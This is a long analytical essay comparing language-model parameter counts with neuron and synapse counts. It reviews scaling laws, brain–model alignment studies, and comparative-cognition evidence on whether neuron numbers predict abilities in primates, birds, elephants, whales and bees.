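OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, each with 49,152 of the units usually called neurons, or about 4.7 million in all. For the human brain, *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects estimates of 30 to 138 billion neurons and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. The 138 billion is the sum of the highest figures for each part of the brain, and nobody has counted that many. Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron counts every synapse twice, once for each neuron it joins, so Nowinski halves the result and gets between 15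 trillion and 2,070 trillion synapses.

| What counts as equivalent | GPT-3 | Human brain | GPT-3 relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter and one neuron | 175 billion | 86 billion | 2 times as large |
| One parameter and one synapse, low estimate | 175 billion | 15 trillion | 1/86 |
| One parameter and one synapse, high estimate | 175 billion | 2,070 trillion | 1/12,000 |
| One unit and one neuron | 4.7 million | 86 billion | 1/18,000 |

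So GPT-3 is either twice the size of a human brain or a sixteenth of the size of a mouse's.

Matching parameters to synapses is the easiest choice to defend, since both set the strength of a connection, but the two estimates of the number of synapses differ by a factor of 138. Using one average for the whole brain also gives misleading totals. Nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons are granule cells, which receive around five synapses each. At Nowinski's middle figure of 10,000 synapses per neuron, the cerebellum would have 345 trillion synapses. Counting by cell type gives no more than about two trillion, including those on some 15 million Purkinje cells with up to 100,000 synapses each.

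Healthy people also differ greatly in how many neurons they have. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* describes a study of 94 Danes whose cortical neuron counts ranged from 14.7 billion to 32 billion. The highest count was 2.2 times the lowest, which is not far below the threefold difference that Herculano-Houzel estimates between whole human and gorilla brains. Yet no one thinks the Danes differed from one another the way people differ from gorillas. Brain mass did not predict an individual's neuron count in Goriely's small sample of five women's brains, where the second lightest brain had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest.

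Even exact counts wouldn't provide an exchange rate, because a synapse and a parameter do different jobs. They may be similar in precision. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, points out that some chips now store a parameter as one of only 16 possible values, and that synapses also seem to have a limited number of strengths. But a synapse carries information about which neurons it joins as well. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that it takes 37 bits to pick out one target among 100 billion neurons, far more than the few bits needed for the strength. In a typical layer of a language model, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so there is nothing to pick out. (Learning probably can't use all 37 bits, since a neuron can only form new synapses with cells its branches can reach.)

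Models can also use a parameter in many places at once. An image-recognition network can slide a filter with nine parameters across a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A brain can't reuse a synapse this way, so it would need about 450,000 synapses to do the same thing. But some models leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Some of these differences make the brain look too large compared with a model and others make it look too small, and it isn't clear how to work out the net effect.

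### What else changes from one species to the next

Even with an agreed way to convert brain size into model size, comparing species wouldn't isolate the effect of size, because species never differ in neuron count alone. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* notes that body size correlates with many features of how an animal lives, and that species with larger brains tend to live longer. According to Vanderbilt University's *Why does it take humans so long to mature* (2018), Herculano-Houzel found that how long warm-blooded animals live and when they mature may depend more on the number of neurons in the cortex than on body size.

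If that is right, the species with the most neurons also have the most time to learn. When they do better on a test, the cause could be the neurons or the extra years. A long life may even be why they have large brains. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes a proposal by Merker that the cortex has to be big enough to store what an animal needs to know over its life.

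Biologists could separate the two if they found a group of animals in which brain size and time to mature didn't go together. Octopuses, squid and their relatives may be such a group. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found no consistent relationship between their brain size and age at maturity. Species with larger brains matured later using each species' oldest recorded age at maturity, but the relationship was uncertain for the average age and, if anything, slightly negative for the youngest. It would be premature to call this a counterexample, because the records are sparse and biologists often have to judge maturity indirectly from body size or egg development.

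Researchers can change a model's size and keep everything else the same. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf built 22 versions of a standard image-recognition network, from a sixteenth of its normal width to four times that width, and another 11 with different numbers of layers. They trained networks on the same collections of photographs, and separately varied the number of photographs from one per category to the full set. They repeated some runs with three random seeds. The equivalent in animals would be to raise macaques that differed only in their number of neurons under identical conditions, and then repeat the experiment with shorter childhoods.

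So if findings from animals and models seem to conflict about the effect of size alone, the models are better evidence, but only when they come from controlled experiments. Models from rival companies differ in training data and design as well as size, much as species differ in more than brain size. That is probably why a smaller PaLM model could beat GPT-3 on some tasks.

### A larger brain with the same amount of experience

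Developers usually increase the training data along with the model, whereas a species that evolves more neurons doesn't automatically get more experience. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion, and trained their own model on 20 tokens per parameter. By their scaling law, making both that model and its data ten times larger would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, and the extra data would account for more than 60 percent of the improvement.

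Words are the easiest kind of experience to compare. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10.5 billion words, roughly a hundredth of what Hoffmann's model was trained on. This calculation ignores what people see, hear and touch, but brains still seem to have far more connections relative to their experience than the model does. With 100 trillion synapses, a common textbook estimate, a person has about 40,000 synapses for every second of an 80-year life. A scaling law fitted to models with many tokens per parameter may therefore be a poor guide to what extra neurons would do for a brain.

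Gros uses the link between size and training to suggest why human brains didn't grow any larger:

1. A model with twice as many parameters needs about twice as much data to make full use of them. Each token also takes twice as much computing, so the total training compute goes up four times. In general, it grows with the square of the model's size.
2. Suppose it takes 15 years to train a human brain of normal size. A brain twice as large would then need 60 years.
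3. Gros says that performance in machine learning stays fairly flat for most of training and rises quickly towards the end. A person with a doubled brain would therefore do worse than other people for the first 40 or 50 years, and only then overtake them.

Evolution would probably not favour such a brain, however good it eventually became. Gros offers this as a hypothesis and accepts that other limits, such as energy use, may have determined brain size.

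The second step conflates compute with time. If a brain has twice as many neurons and synapses, all working at once, it does twice as much computing every second, so four times the compute would take 30 years, not 60. The third step is doubtful too. In Hoffmann's scaling law, a larger model has a lower loss than a smaller one for any given amount of data, so it starts ahead and extra training puts it further ahead. That law describes finished training runs, though, and may not hold partway through a childhood. Some evidence also points the other way. Gokce and Schrimpf found that larger image models needed many more pictures to reach the same similarity to a primate's visual system.

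Real species don't fit the square rule well either. If humans have three times as many neurons as gorillas, a gorilla's brain should be fully trained in a ninth of the time, or 20 months, when gorillas are still nursing. The corrected rule gives five years, which is more plausible but still well before female gorillas usually have their first young. The argument still supports the claim that a larger learner needs more experience to get the full benefit of its size, and that an animal can get this only by learning for longer or by learning more from each experience.

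### What an animal inherits

Some animal abilities depend little on experience. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and when mothers of one species raised pups of another, the pups still dug like their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate or depends on innate wiring that makes certain things easy to learn. For example, young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they leave the nest. They inherit the tendency to make maps, but each rat has to learn what goes on its map.

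Developers choose a language model's design, but its parameters start as random numbers, so training has to provide what an animal gets from both evolution and a lifetime of learning. Zador suggests that this training could equally be called "supervised evolution". In a 2025 remark quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a similar contrast, saying that "we're not building animals" because AI training imitates what people have put on the internet.

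Evolution can't hand down a finished human brain, however, because the genome is much too small to describe one. Zador's figures allow a rough calculation:

- The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome can hold about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte.
- A brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses for each has 100 trillion synapses. At 37 bits each, listing them would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

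The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. A nematode's genome, however, can hold around 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons takes only about 91,000.

Larger animals must therefore inherit rules for wiring a brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours", instead of a list of connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether short rules could encode a complicated skill, using two artificial networks. One had about 600,000 connections and learned to recognise handwritten digits. The other, which stood in for the genome, had about 2,000 parameters. It took the labels of any two neurons in the first network and gave the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the small one to it,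 and rebuilt the large one from the small one.

The rebuilt network got 94 percent of digits right before any further training, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained network and 10 percent for guessing. With its connections compressed more than 1,000-fold, it still got 79 percent right. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76 percent. The "genome" gave it a head start, but it then learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. The experiment makes it believable that a small genome can encode a skill, although 1,000-fold compression is far short of 600,000-fold.

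Innate wiring complicates comparisons of size in two ways. First, a behaviour may be mostly the product of evolution, as a spider's web may be, and so be poor evidence of what the animal's neurons can learn. This is less of a problem with arbitrary tasks, such as finding the odd one out among wooden objects, because evolution can't have prepared an animal for those particular objects. Second, genomes don't grow in step with brains. The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, and the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. As brains get bigger, the genome can specify a smaller share of their connections, and repeated circuits or learning have to supply the rest. AI models don't have this bottleneck, because developers can copy every parameter of a trained model exactly.

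Zador also concluded that only a machine built on the same principles as a brain could match human abilities, but this forecast has held up less well than his arithmetic. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since gone far beyond that, with no genome and little resemblance to a brain's wiring.

### Whether models and brains reach similar solutions

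Systems with different origins can end up alike. Vertebrates and cephalopods evolved camera-like eyes separately, because both needed to see. If brains and AI models also reach the same solutions to the same problems, their different histories may not matter much when comparing them.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, tested this idea on 630 models (36 language and 594 vision). They used existing brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models read a caption for each one. The researchers checked whether photographs that produced similar activity inside a model also produced similar activity in a person's brain.

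Better models matched the brain more closely. The correlation between a model's test scores and its similarity to the brain was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. (This doesn't mean that the language models were 89 percent like a brain. A set of models could all be very unlike brains and still show a high correlation.)

The people in the scanner were looking at pictures, so the 2026 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* cautions that the higher figure, for language, reflects "visual-semantic alignment". The models and the brains may have represented what was in a scene in similar ways, but the study didn't test whether they process language similarly. This caveat undermines the 2025 version's interpretation of the gap between 0.89 and 0.53 as a sign that language pushes models towards brain-like solutions more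 strongly than vision does.

The results from training also make the link between ability and similarity to the brain look weaker. In the language models that Shen and colleagues followed, measured similarity levelled off after about 10 percent of the training text, when test scores were only about halfway to their final level.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a similar ceiling in their controlled experiment. They tested how well a model's internal activity could predict the responses of neurons in four visual areas of the macaque brain to new pictures. They also tested whether the model confused the same objects as primates do. On a scale where 1 is the best score the data allow, the results followed these curves:

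- match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^−0.16
- match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^−0.06

Here *C* is the training compute in units of 10^13 operations. If compute rises a hundredfold, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, the match to behaviour rises from 0.30 to 0.47, while the match to neurons rises only from 0.39 to 0.44. The match to neurons never passes 0.48, however much compute developers add. The match to behaviour approaches a perfect score, but so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take about 10^32 operations, some 50 million times the compute Google used for PaLM, though an extrapolation that long deserves little weight.

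As these models grew, they made more of the mistakes that primates make without becoming much more like primates internally. This is a reason not to infer a shared mechanism from shared behaviour. This result doesn't flatly contradict the study of 630 models, because similarity that rises steeply among weak models and then levels off will still produce a positive correlation overall. But Shen and colleagues also say that similarity keeps rising as models approach top scores on standard tests, which is harder to reconcile with a ceiling.

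A larger follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), compared more than 600 models with eight sets of recordings from macaques and humans, including the scans that Shen's team had used. Similarity levelled off in all eight as the models and their training data grew, which supports the ceiling. Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement, though, because the biggest gains came from using more brain recordings to fit the formula that translates a model's activity into a brain's. Training models directly on brain recordings usually helped as well. So the ceiling applies to models trained only on ordinary vision tasks and measured with limited data, and it may not be a fixed limit on how brain-like an artificial network can become.

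The follow-up also found that the models converged somewhat. After a little training, a recurrent network modelled on the visual system matched the brain much better than transformers did. With more training, the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake the recurrent network. This suggests that wiring matters most when experience is scarce, as it is for most animals. However, none of these studies compared brains of different sizes, so even perfect convergence in vision wouldn't show what extra neurons do.

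### Comparisons that don't need an exchange rate

Researchers can still learn about one kind of network by studying another. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, suggest judging an analogy between two systems by whether they face similar constraints and whether it leads to ideas that neither field would have reached alone. Claims about networks in general can pass both tests. The proof that a network without a middle layer can't learn "one or the other, but not both" depends on how the units are connected, so it applies whether they are cells or numbers in a computer. Biologists can use it to look for the part of a bee's brain that serves as the middle layer. Researchers can also test in models whether a larger learner needs more experience, then look for the same pattern in animals, without deciding how many parameters equal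 a synapse.

Animals can also show that something is possible. Honeybees have only about a million neurons, so their success with odour mixtures shows that this kind of learning doesn't need a large brain. A bee's failure at some other task would be much less informative, because a different million-neuron network might succeed.

Equating a model with a species is harder to justify, as in the prediction that a model will have human abilities once it has as many parameters as the human brain has synapses. The synapse count alone makes that threshold uncertain by a factor of 138, before considering experience or inherited wiring. A sudden gain in ability between monkeys and apes would be less problematic evidence, because it would show that jumps can happen in at least one family of learning systems. Developers would still have to train models of different sizes to find out at what size to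 expect a jump in their own.

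## Whether the number of neurons predicts what animals can do

If extra neurons bring extra abilities, species with more neurons should do better on tests. Biologists have looked for this pattern for decades, at first using brain size because they had no cell counts. Absolute brain size, brain size relative to the body, and the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium have each predicted ability best in at least one study, depending on the animals and the task.

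### Brain size and general ability in primates

In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared several brain measures with an estimate of general cognitive ability in about two dozen genera of primates. The estimate came from an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled many laboratory tests to find which genera tended to do well whatever the task. Absolute brain size predicted this ability best, while the encephalization quotient and similar measures, which remove the effect of body size, predicted it poorly. Measures based on the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, did no better than whole-brain size.

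Later work on primates mostly agrees. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, the best predictors are consistently absolute brain size or the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

Deaner told Grand Valley State University that completely controlling for body size "is almost certainly a mistake", but he thought some correction was probably necessary because a larger body gives the brain more signals to handle. Without one, elephants and whales ought to be cleverer than people. *A farewell to EQ* estimates the correction by comparing males and females in primate species where one sex is much bigger, assuming that the sexes are equally capable. In these comparisons, brain mass rises with body mass to the power of only about 0.27. An animal ten times as heavy as another would therefore need a brain 1.9 times as large to be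 equally capable, compared with 5.6 times as large under the exponent of 3/4 often used for the encephalization quotient. The smaller correction also fits the results of cognitive tests better.

Large-brained primates may do well on tests for reasons other than better thinking. *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size* (2026) found that brain size predicted sensory and motor abilities about as well as cognitive ones. A monkey with sharper eyes and more skilful hands will probably do better at finding hidden food, even if it reasons no better. These effects are hard to separate because, as *Whatever you want* points out, body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in primate brain size. Little variation is left for other factors to explain, and studies of it often contradict one another.

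### Self-control in 36 species

Evan MacLean and colleagues ran the same experiments on many species instead of pooling old ones. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), they tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks:

- In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube. The animal fails a trial if it reaches straight for the food and bumps into the side.
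- In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move the food to container B. It fails if it doesn't search B first.

MacLean and colleagues found that absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success and explained considerably more of the variation than relative brain volume. Across all the species, relative volume had no significant effect. Among primates it predicted performance, but less well than absolute volume. Primates that ate a wider range of foods also did better, while those that lived in larger groups did not.

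Brain volume was only loosely related to individual species' scores. On the cylinder task, capuchin monkeys (brain volume 67 cubic centimetres) scored 95.9 percent and gorillas (490 cubic centimetres) scored 94.4 percent. Coyotes scored 95 percent, but grey wolves, whose brains are about 50 percent larger, scored 77 percent.

It is also doubtful that the tasks measured self-control. Michael Beran argued in *The comparative science of "self-control"* that they don't tell us how self-control evolved, because the animals never had to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) agree in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, and regard the cylinder task as a test of holding back a movement. They are more critical of the A-not-B task, because each animal had only one trial and MacLean's team seem to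 have counted searching a third container, which had never held food, as a failure of self-control. However, the link with absolute brain size holds when the cylinder task is taken by itself, so it doesn't depend on the A-not-B task.

### Neuron density and judging quantities

In *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022) tested neuron measures as well as brain size. They combined 49 studies in which 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals had to judge quantities, for example by choosing the larger of two piles of food. The team included Cantlon and Piantadosi, who hold that extra capacity is enough to produce new abilities.

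They summarised each species' precision by its Weber fraction, *w*. The model assumes that an animal's impression of a quantity *n* is a little different each time, with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*. The chance that it picks the larger of two quantities *a* and *b* is then

Φ( (*b* − *a*) / (*w* √(*a*² + *b*²)) )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. An animal with a *w* of 0.2 would choose 12 over 10 about 74 percent of the time. With a *w* of 0.5, it would need a choice between 10 and 15 to do nearly as well.

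The strongest predictors of a low *w* were the density of neurons in the cortex or pallium and, in primates, general cognitive ability as estimated by the meta-analysis Deaner had used. Relative brain size, group size and the amount of fruit in the diet had weaker effects, and the number of neurons in the cerebellum had no effect. In an analysis of the 15 primate species alone, relative brain size and the number of neurons in the cerebellum both mattered more.

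This is weak support for neuron count. Density is a different quantity, and in most mammals other than primates it falls as the number of neurons rises. The study also couldn't test counts properly, because only 12 species had published ones. For the other primates, Bryer and colleagues calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass, using

neurons = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891

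For these species, the "neuron count" adds no information beyond brain mass, so it can't show which of the two matters. Testing each predictor separately also means that a measure could do well merely because it correlates with another.

### Neuron counts and innovation in birds

The best evidence that neuron count predicts what animals can do comes from wild birds. The University of Barcelona's *Quantification of neuron numbers in over hundred avian species* describes a 2022 study by Daniel Sol and colleagues, who assembled counts for 111 species. They measured intelligence by how often ornithologists had reported each species eating a new food or finding food in a new way, using more than 4,400 reports published in 204 journals between 1960 and 2020. After leaving out owls, which are hard to observe at night, they compared 99 species.

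People report more innovations from species they watch more often, so Sol's team corrected for the number of papers about each species, the size of its range, whether it lives in cities and several other factors. They also corrected for how closely the species are related. Birds with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, whether or not the analysis took body size into account. The number of neurons in the cerebellum was a weaker predictor, and the number in the brainstem, which has less to do with cognition, was weaker still.

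In Sol's study, birds with denser brains innovated less, even though neuron density was the brain measure that best predicted how well animals judged quantities in Bryer's study. Larger bird brains have more neurons but pack them less densely, so a behaviour that increases with one will tend to decrease with the other. In Bryer's sample, density may partly have reflected the kind of animal, since most mammals other than primates have low neuron density and judged quantities less well than birds did. Sol's study has many more neuron counts and compares birds only with other birds, so it is better evidence on whether number or density matters.

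The number of pallial neurons also helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about absolute and relative brain size. The birds with the most pallial neurons had brains that were large both in absolute terms and relative to their bodies, and the two measures together accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in pallial neuron count. An ostrich has a large brain mainly because it has a large body. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that innovation in birds follows relative brain size and not absolute size, because heavy birds such as ostriches, emus and turkeys rarely innovate.

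*Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found almost no correlation between innovation and brain size across 144 bird species, but it used simple correlations without Sol's corrections. A lack of reported innovations doesn't prove that a bird can't innovate. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* describes success on a new task in the group that includes emus and ostriches. Birds with more pallial neurons also spend longer in the nest, so some of their advantage could come from a longer upbringing.

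| Ability | Animals compared | Best brain measure | Measures that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General performance on tests | About 24 genera of primates | Absolute brain size | Encephalization quotient |
| Self-control | 36 species, 23 of them primates | Absolute brain size | Relative brain size |
| Judging quantities | 33 species of birds and mammals | Neuron density in the cortex or pallium | Relative brain size; neurons in the cerebellum |
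| Innovation in the wild | 99 species of birds | Number of neurons in the pallium | Neurons in the brainstem; neuron density |

*Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem across 39 carnivore species, which further complicates the question of whether the number of neurons predicts what animals can do.

### Birds as a test of a different brain design

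Birds, whose pallial neurons are grouped in clusters, last shared an ancestor with mammals more than 300 million years ago. If the number of neurons matters more than their arrangement, a bird and a primate with the same number of neurons should have similar abilities.

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion pallial neurons in a brain of 21 grams, slightly more than a rhesus macaque has in its cortex, although the monkey's brain is about four times as heavy.

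Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, and compared their scores with MacLean's. The table also gives neuron counts for some of the species. The ape counts come from the formula that Bryer's team used. That formula overestimates the number for humans, so the ape counts may be too high as well.

| Species | Cylinder score | Brain volume (cubic centimetres) | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
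|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 | 7.5 billion (estimated) |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 | 1.2 billion |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 | 0.5 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 96% | 67 | 1.1 billion |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 | 9.7 billion (estimated) |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 | 1.7 billion |

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron counts might explain how birds match apes with such small brains, but the counts explain only part of it. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's but has perhaps six times as many neurons in the relevant region, so the difference is smaller in neurons than in size, but it remains. Jackdaws scored higher than gorillas despite having about a twentieth of the neurons.

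Across ten bird species, larger brains went with higher cylinder scores, as expected. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than relative volume, though both had an effect. If a bird succeeded on 75 percent of trials, the fitted model would predict about 83 percent for a bird with twice the brain volume, assuming the model used natural logarithms. Chappell (2016) concludes in *Bird brains* that absolute size helps explain differences within a group of related animals but not between groups.

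The cylinder task may be too easy to reveal much about large brains. Once a species scores 100 percent, extra neurons can't improve its result. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, found that great tits, whose brains are a thousandth the size of a chimpanzee's, scored 80 percent, the same as rhesus macaques. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* reports comparable success in guppies, whose brains are less than a hundredth the size of the smallest in MacLean's study.

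For a broader comparison, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a set of tests that Esther Herrmann and colleagues had designed for apes and children. They tested eight hand-raised ravens, which chose with their beaks. The tasks included following a reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger amount of food, working out which cloth would pull food closer, and using a person's pointing or gaze to find food. They tested the ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age, though one bird dropped out early, and compared them with the chimpanzees and orangutans from the original experiments.

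The ravens did about as well as the apes with quantities and with reading an experimenter's intentions. They did slightly worse on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly worse at keeping track of where things were. Their scores didn't change much after four months. (Pika and colleagues call the difference between the species' profiles significant, but the *p*-value they give, 0.059, is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.)

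This shows that a clustered pallium can support many of the same abilities as a layered cortex. It is weaker evidence about neuron count, because the tests don't separate species very well. Macaques and baboons also scored much like chimpanzees, despite having far fewer cortical neurons. Four species of parrot did no better than guessing on nearly all the tests, although parrots have as many pallial neurons as crows and have done well in other experiments.

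Birds may also be a less independent test of architecture than they seem. Pika and colleagues cite anatomical work by Stacho and others, which found that the internal organisation of the bird pallium resembles that of the mammalian cortex. Barron and colleagues trace new abilities to changes in wiring, but they put birds and mammals in the same type, so similar performance in the two groups doesn't contradict their theory.

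### A survey of two birds and two primates

AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, wanted to know whether the arrangement of neurons affects intelligence when their number is fixed. If birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons are equally intelligent, workable brain designs may be fairly easy to find, given enough neurons. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) paired the owl monkey with the grey parrot, which each have about 1.5 billion neurons, and the squirrel monkey with the blue-and-yellow macaw, which each have about 3.1 billion.

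The researchers collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and, where possible, removed details that would identify them as birds or primates. Participants then rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed. AI Impacts reports 83 participants, apparently made up of 77 online workers who had understood the instructions and an earlier panel of six that included the study's author.

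Overall, participants rated the two animals with more neurons higher and didn't consistently favour either birds or primates. But this advantage came almost entirely from tool use, where the two animals led by more than 3.5 points. On navigation and choice of shelter, the owl monkey scored 1.5 points higher than the macaw despite having half the neurons. On caring for young, the three animals with enough data scored about the same.

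The tool-use result is fragile because AI Impacts found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and took this as evidence that they don't. Grey parrots have used tools in captivity. Both animals are warier of new objects than the other two, and people have studied them less than squirrel monkeys. The participants were non-experts judging short summaries, and AI Impacts describes the method as noisy and unvalidated.

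Matching the animals by whole-brain neuron counts was also questionable, because most neurons are in the cerebellum in mammals but in the pallium in parrots. The grey parrot has about 850 million pallial neurons, about twice the owl monkey's 440 million cortical neurons, and these are the regions that should matter most. The survey is a sensible way to pose the question but provides very little evidence for an answer.

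Another test of parrots gave the opposite result. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* found that grey parrots were better than macaws at waiting for a preferred reward. The macaws were different species from the one whose neurons Olkowicz's team counted, but two of the species were large, so the result doesn't fit a simple ranking by neuron count.

### Elephants, whales and bees

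African elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, which rules out whole-brain neuron count as a general measure of intelligence. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best guide to cognition. When they counted the elephant's neurons, they found that the excess was all in the cerebellum, which has about 45 neurons for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of about four in other mammals. They suggest that the extra neurons control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate.

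The cortex-only version of the theory fits elephants better. With 5.6 billion cortical neurons, elephants should be a little less capable than great apes and more capable than monkeys. This seems plausible, since Asian elephants cooperate to pull in food, and at least one has passed the mirror test. The African elephant's encephalization quotient is 1.3, the same as that of camels and walruses, which predicts much less ability. Still, the neuron count comes from one adult male, and few experiments have given elephants and apes the same tasks.

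Whales are a bigger problem for the idea that neuron counts predict ability. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated from tissue slices that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. That is more than twice the usual human figure and more than researchers found in any of 94 Danish brains they also studied in slices. If the estimate is correct, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown or cortical neuron count isn't enough to explain human abilities.

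The pilot whale count may well be too high. For the minke whale, counting neurons in slices of cortex gave four times as many as counting them after dissolving the tissue. If the pilot whale count were too high by the same factor, the true number would be about 9 billion, roughly as many as a gorilla has. But the two whales are not closely related, and an error in one count is only weak evidence of an equal error in the other. The pilot whale remains the most serious potential counterexample to the theory.

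Honeybees can learn an abstract rule with only about a million neurons, which makes it harder to predict what an animal can do from its neuron count. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to choose the arm of a maze marked with the same colour they had seen at the entrance. The bees then matched striped patterns they had never been trained on, and bees trained on smells also applied the rule to colours. Other bees learned to choose the option that differed from the one at the entrance.

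This doesn't mean that bees match larger animals in general. Bryer and colleagues describe an experiment in which bees trained with rewards alone told four items from eight only 54 percent of the time. When the experimenters also punished wrong choices, the bees reached 64 percent. That corresponds to a *w* of about 1.25, which is much less precise than the 0.5 that allows an animal to tell 10 from 15.

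A simple circuit may be enough for the matching rule. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a model of the bee brain in which neurons respond less strongly to a repeated stimulus. A weak response then means "same" and a strong one means "different", whatever the stimulus is. An animal can follow this rule by remembering only one item, so bees don't refute the claim that more complicated patterns need more memory. But they do show that knowing a rule is abstract does little to help us predict how many neurons it needs.

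### Related species and unsuitable tests

Most of these studies treat each species as separate evidence, but related species resemble each other partly because they share an ancestor. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and all do well on the cylinder task. If they inherited both traits from one ancestor, they are closer to one data point than to four. The same applies to the three crow species that Kabadayi's team tested.

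Statisticians correct for this by estimating how strongly a trait follows the family tree. Bryer and colleagues used the formula

*M* = *λV* + (1 − *λ*)*I*

where

- *M* is a table of how similar each pair of species should be;
- *V* is the same table as predicted by the family tree alone;
- *I* is a table that treats all species as unrelated;
- *λ* is a number between 0 and 1, which the model estimates from the data.

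At a *λ* of 0, each species counts as independent evidence, and at 1, the family tree fully determines how much the evidence from different species overlaps. Sol's team estimated a *λ* above zero, so relatedness did matter. In 2017 Herculano-Houzel reported that the number of cortical or pallial neurons predicted self-control scores better than brain volume did, but Sol's team object that this analysis didn't rule out an effect of relatedness.

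Correcting for body size doesn't fix the errors caused by combining very different animals in one analysis. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* shows that when a single line relates brain size to body size in both insectivores and monkeys, the largest-brained monkeys appear to have small brains for their bodies and the smallest-brained insectivores appear to have large ones. It recommends comparing animals only within groups that share a brain plan. That is safer, but it leaves fewer species to compare, often with a narrow range of brain sizes.

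Comparing individuals of one species avoids the problem of relatedness, but the results are mixed. Larger-brained dog breeds did better on a test of holding back an action, according to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*. In mice, neuron counts in several brain regions didn't predict individuals' scores on a set of tests. Raccoons that did best with a puzzle box had more cells in the hippocampus, though Bryer and colleagues note that the extra cells may have been glia. Healthy animals of one species usually differ much less than species do, so a weak result within a species isn't strong evidence against an effect between species.

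A test can also suit one animal's body or past experience better than another's. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck found that gibbons, which had failed to pull in food with a string flat on the ground, succeeded when he raised the string. Their long, hooked fingers suit swinging from branches and make it hard to pick things up from a flat surface. Four of the bird species in MacLean's study improved during the cylinder task, which suggests that they were still learning what a transparent tube is. Kabadayi's crows, which already had experience with transparent objects, did not improve.

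Motives and upbringing also affect how animals perform. Pika's ravens were tested by the two people who had hand-raised them, while the parrots that failed the same tests worked with people who hadn't raised them. Pika and colleagues also suggest that ravens, which steal one another's hidden food, may have seen the experimenter as a competitor. Species may still differ, but a failure is much harder to interpret than a success. Cleaner fish and chimpanzees both failed one especially difficult task, in which an animal has to point to the smaller of two portions to receive the larger.

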